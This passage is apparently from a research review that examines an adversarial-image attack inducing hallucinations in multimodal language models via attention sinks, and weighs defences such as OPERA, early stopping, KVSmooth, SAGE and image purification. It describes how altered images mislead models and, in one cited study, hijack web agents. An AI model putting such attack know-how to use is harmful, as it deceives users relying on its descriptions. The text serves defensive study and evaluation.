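Mirage in the Eyes illustrates its claim with LRV-Instruction, where 75.54% of words were hallucinated during the attack, more than in plain MiniGPT-4. But LRV-Instruction offered no protection even before the attack. On clean images its HSR was 67.19%, against 58.13% for plain MiniGPT-4, which reached only 64.59% under attack with beam search.

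These methods were designed to reduce ordinary hallucination, not to handle adversarial images. VCD may even make such images more harmful. It favours words that the given picture supports and a distorted copy does not. Distortion could wipe out the attacker's small changes in the copy, so the comparison might amplify their effect. LURE's second model takes images as input, so an altered picture could mislead it too.

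Wang and colleagues report no tests of random noise on the defended models. On undefended MiniGPT-4 with beam search, noise alone had nearly as much effect as the attack, so part of the increase on the defended model may not be due to the attack's design.

### What OPERA's failure suggests

OPERA penalizes the pattern that the attack tries to create, but it did not reduce the attack's effect. On LLaVA-1.5, the largest increase in HSR was 5.59 points with OPERA and 5.45 without it. On MiniGPT-4, it was 17.07 points with OPERA and 6.46 without it.

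Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA is less effective against manipulated attention because it deals only with sinks that occur naturally. This explanation is incomplete, because natural and induced sinks both appear as columns in the attention map. The attack works on a single layer near the end of the network, the second-to-last in LLaVA-1.5 and the third-to-last in MiniGPT-4, so OPERA could miss the sinks if its penalty is based on another layer. The sinks could also be too strong for the penalty to overcome.

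The other explanation is that many of the added errors don't come from sinks. Measuring the attention columns in OPERA's answers to clean and altered images would help decide between the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report this measurement.

### Stopping before the sink

The sixth mitigation, a cruder one, monitors attention as the model writes and ends the answer before a sink token appears. If the errors follow sinks, this should remove them, but it also makes the description shorter.

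Wang and colleagues tested it on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. The table gives the average length of the captions, the share of hallucinated words (HWR) and GPT-4's rating of how well written they were.

| Model | Condition | Words | HWR | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Clean, full answer | 102.89 | 77.27% | 8.58 |
| InstructBLIP | Clean, stopped early | 46.51 | 52.56% | 5.55 |
| InstructBLIP | Attacked (budget 8), stopped early | 46.31 | 69.99% | 5.28 |
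| MiniGPT-4 | Clean, full answer | 79.70 | 56.02% | 8.81 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Clean, stopped early | 51.05 | 53.67% | 6.39 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Attacked (budget 8), stopped early | 51.88 | 59.87% | 5.69 |

The paper's text wrongly says that caption length fell by 45.36% and quality by 63.67%. The published figures show that these are the shares that remained on InstructBLIP, so length actually fell by about 55% and quality by about 36%. On MiniGPT-4, captions became about 35% shorter and their quality score fell by about 29%.

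The results cast doubt on the theory that sinks cause the errors. With early stopping, the attack raised InstructBLIP's HWR by 17.43 points, from 52.56% to 69.99%. Without early stopping, the largest increase with greedy search was 1.12 points, although a model that starts at 77.27% has less room to get worse. If the method works as described, all the errors in a shortened answer come before any detected sink, so the altered image must also cause errors in some other way.

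These errors come early, since a 46-word answer is only about a sentence and a half long at InstructBLIP's average of about 31 words per sentence in full captions. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of image-text similarity, natural sinks appear later, where a description starts to diverge from the picture.

Even on clean images, more than half of the words in the shortened captions counted as hallucinated. MiniGPT-4's captions were about a third shorter when they ended before a sink, but their HWR fell by only 2.35 points. HWR fell much more on InstructBLIP, but cutting its captions to the same length at random points might have had a similar effect, since errors tend to come late anyway.

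All of this depends on how well the method detects sinks, and Wang and colleagues give no figures for that. Sinks are hard to detect because they show up as columns in the attention map only after later tokens have attended to them. Jiang and colleagues point out that the model therefore has to generate for several more steps before a sink can be found, and then go back. If the detector missed many sinks, some of the remaining errors could have come from them.

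### Two missing controls

The paper's only baseline is random noise, which can't show whether the errors come from sinks or from distorted image features. A better baseline would use the same budget and number of rounds without targeting sinks, for example by pushing the image encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. If captions of the resulting images contained just as many new errors, sinks wouldn't be needed to explain the attack's success. Wang and colleagues mention varying the weight of the embedding loss before setting it to 1, but they don't report the results. Even those results would only compare versions of an attack that targets sinks.

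Counting the sinks in answers to clean and altered images across the whole dataset would also help. Wang and colleagues show how the sink moves in one example, the breakfast photograph, but they don't report how often the attack creates new sinks or how much attention these draw. The count matters most for transfer, because the attacker never sees the target model's attention. It would show whether the target forms more sinks, and whether the images that produce the most sinks also produce the most errors.

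The strongest test would be to keep the altered picture and disable only the sink, for instance by stopping later tokens from attending to it. If the errors then disappeared, the sink would be part of the cause. Other researchers have since intervened on sinks inside models, but they did so to reduce hallucination or study attention, not to explain this attack.

### Later work on response sinks

Jiang and colleagues' method, KVSmooth, doesn't remove sinks but weakens their influence on what follows. It blends each new token's key and value with those of the token before it:

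new key = (1 − λ) × own key + λ × previous key

KVSmooth applies the same rule to the value. A larger λ leaves less of the token's own content for later tokens to use. KVSmooth sets λ higher for tokens that spread their attention evenly, because these tend to become sinks.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with a version that uses the same λ for every token, to test whether targeting likely sinks matters. The table gives sentence-level CHAIR, the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture.

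| Model | No smoothing | Same λ for all tokens | Higher λ for likely sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.8 | 36.2 | 18.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 61.4 | 47.8 | 42.2 |

Targeting likely sinks helped on all three models. It accounted for most of the improvement on LLaVA-1.5, but uniform smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement on the other two.

The result for LLaVA-1.5 may overstate the role of sinks. With that model's settings, λ is at least 0.7 for every token, so no token in the smoothed layers keeps more than 30% of its own key and value. Jiang and colleagues chose λ separately for the uniform version, to best balance naming real objects against avoiding invented ones. If that λ was much lower, heavier smoothing of all tokens could explain part of the gap.

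They also describe the link between evenly spread attention and hallucination as causal, but the weak correlation they found can't establish that. The smoothing experiment is better evidence because it changes the model and then measures the result. It makes a causal role for response sinks more plausible, although it used standard benchmarks rather than images altered by this attack.

Shukla and Kira's method, SAGE, checks the model's grounding in the image whenever the model writes punctuation or a connecting word. It compares the part of the image the model is attending to with the part that most influenced the words it has just written, then strengthens or weakens the model's attention to the image. Shukla and Kira found that 88.4% of errors came within five steps of such a token, but this is hard to interpret without the same rate for correct words. They also tested the timing directly.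 When they adjusted attention every ten tokens instead, sentence-level CHAIR on LLaVA-1.5 was 39.4, compared with 21.3 for SAGE.

That is a large difference, but attention sinks aren't needed to explain it. A comma or full stop usually comes at the end of a phrase, when the model has finished naming something and the method can check it. Checks at every tenth token often fall in the middle of a phrase. SAGE identifies its "sinks" from a list of tokens, not from attention, so the experiment supports checking at the ends of phrases, whether or not these tokens attract unusual attention.

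Related evidence comes from text-only models. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) calculated how much attention each token receives on average from the tokens after it. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the highest averages whether an answer was hallucinated. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, usually the token that marks the start of the text. Weaker sinks, which were also important for detection, were more often in the answer.

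The classifier relied mostly on sinks with large values, which can change what the model computes. This fits the idea that some sinks in an answer carry information rather than just absorb spare attention. It doesn't show that sinks cause errors, because a model that no longer represents the facts correctly might form more sinks as a result. Binkowski and colleagues say that establishing the mechanism will require experiments that intervene on the model.

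### Later work on image sinks

Sinks among the image tokens are easier to study because they are present before the model starts its answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues could both remove and create these sinks. When they gave eight random image tokens the same key as the sink in the text, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. Tokens given random keys of the same size drew at most 9%.

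These sinks do little in most of the models that have them. In the four models where removing them barely affected accuracy, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention layer's output, because their value vectors were small. Forcing the attention freed by their removal back onto the image raised attention to the relevant object by as much as 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same.

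In that last result, more attention to the right object did not produce better answers, which counts against the simple argument that sinks cause errors by taking attention away from the picture. However, the test used questions about small details in large pictures. Attention to the image may matter more in a long caption, where the model has more of its own text to rely on.

Other researchers have found signs that image sinks do harm. In *Look Clearly Before Answering*, Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that attention was up to 1.79 times as concentrated in hallucinated answers as in faithful ones. Ignoring the 2 to 10 tokens with the most attention improved scores on MME, a general benchmark for multimodal models, but ignoring more than 10 made them worse. They illustrate why with one attention head in LLaVA-1.5, where the top ten tokens covered empty background. Once those were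 removed, the strongest remaining token was on a man's head, and removing two more tokens removed the man as well.

The two studies may disagree because they used different models. Chen and colleagues made these observations largely on LLaVA-1.5, while Zhang, Martin and colleagues edited newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral families. Chen and colleagues also shared the attention among the remaining tokens, whereas in the other study it mostly returned to the sink in the text.

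A third group reduced hallucination by strengthening what they call image sinks. In *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 5,000 photographs and examined its first two layers. More heads in those layers had many image sinks when the model produced a correct word than when it produced a hallucinated one. Their method finds the head with the most sinks in an early layer and copies its attention map to the other heads. This lowered sentence-level CHAIR from 47.0 to 36.4, although the captions also mentioned slightly fewer real objects. A later version, *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (2025), also reports that strengthening sinks in early layers reduces hallucination.

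This seems to contradict the other findings, but *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* defines a sink very differently. Zhang, Martin and colleagues count an image token as a sink if it draws at least 100 times an equal share of the attention within the image. In *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two*, a token counts if its average attention exceeds 0.0015, or 0.002 in the main tests. With 576 image tokens, an equal share would be about 0.0017, so a head with many such "sinks" spreads its attention widely over the image. *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* argues that this helps the model keep the whole scene in view, and that concentrating on a few tokens loses information, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found.

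These studies of image sinks don't settle whether a sink on a full stop in the answer makes the next sentence less accurate. Jiang and colleagues' smoothing experiment is more relevant to that question.

### Defences proposed but not tested

Wang and colleagues suggest that better defences could come from purifying the image with a diffusion model, using a system prompt that warns the model against hallucination, or developing new training methods. They didn't test any of these against their attack.

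Purification adds noise to an incoming picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, which may also remove the attacker's changes. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on why the attack works, since it acts before the picture reaches the multimodal model. Making the image encoder more robust could have the same advantage, and seems worth trying because the attack transfers better between models that share an encoder. A system prompt seems less promising because it can tell a model to be careful but can't correct details that the encoder has already gotten wrong. Less is More and LRV-Instruction both use new training to try to fix problems in instruction tuning, but HSR still rose under attack with both.

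Simpler filters have had mixed results against a different attack. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), researchers altered product pictures to mislead AI agents that use websites, then applied JPEG compression, blurring or random noise to every product picture on the page. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time after compression, blurring or moderate noise. Stronger noise cut its success rate to 45.7%, but also lowered the agents' accuracy on unaltered pages to 58.5%. That attack used a perturbation budget of 16, at least twice as large as any in Wang and colleagues' tests. Filtering might therefore remove more of the smaller changes, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.
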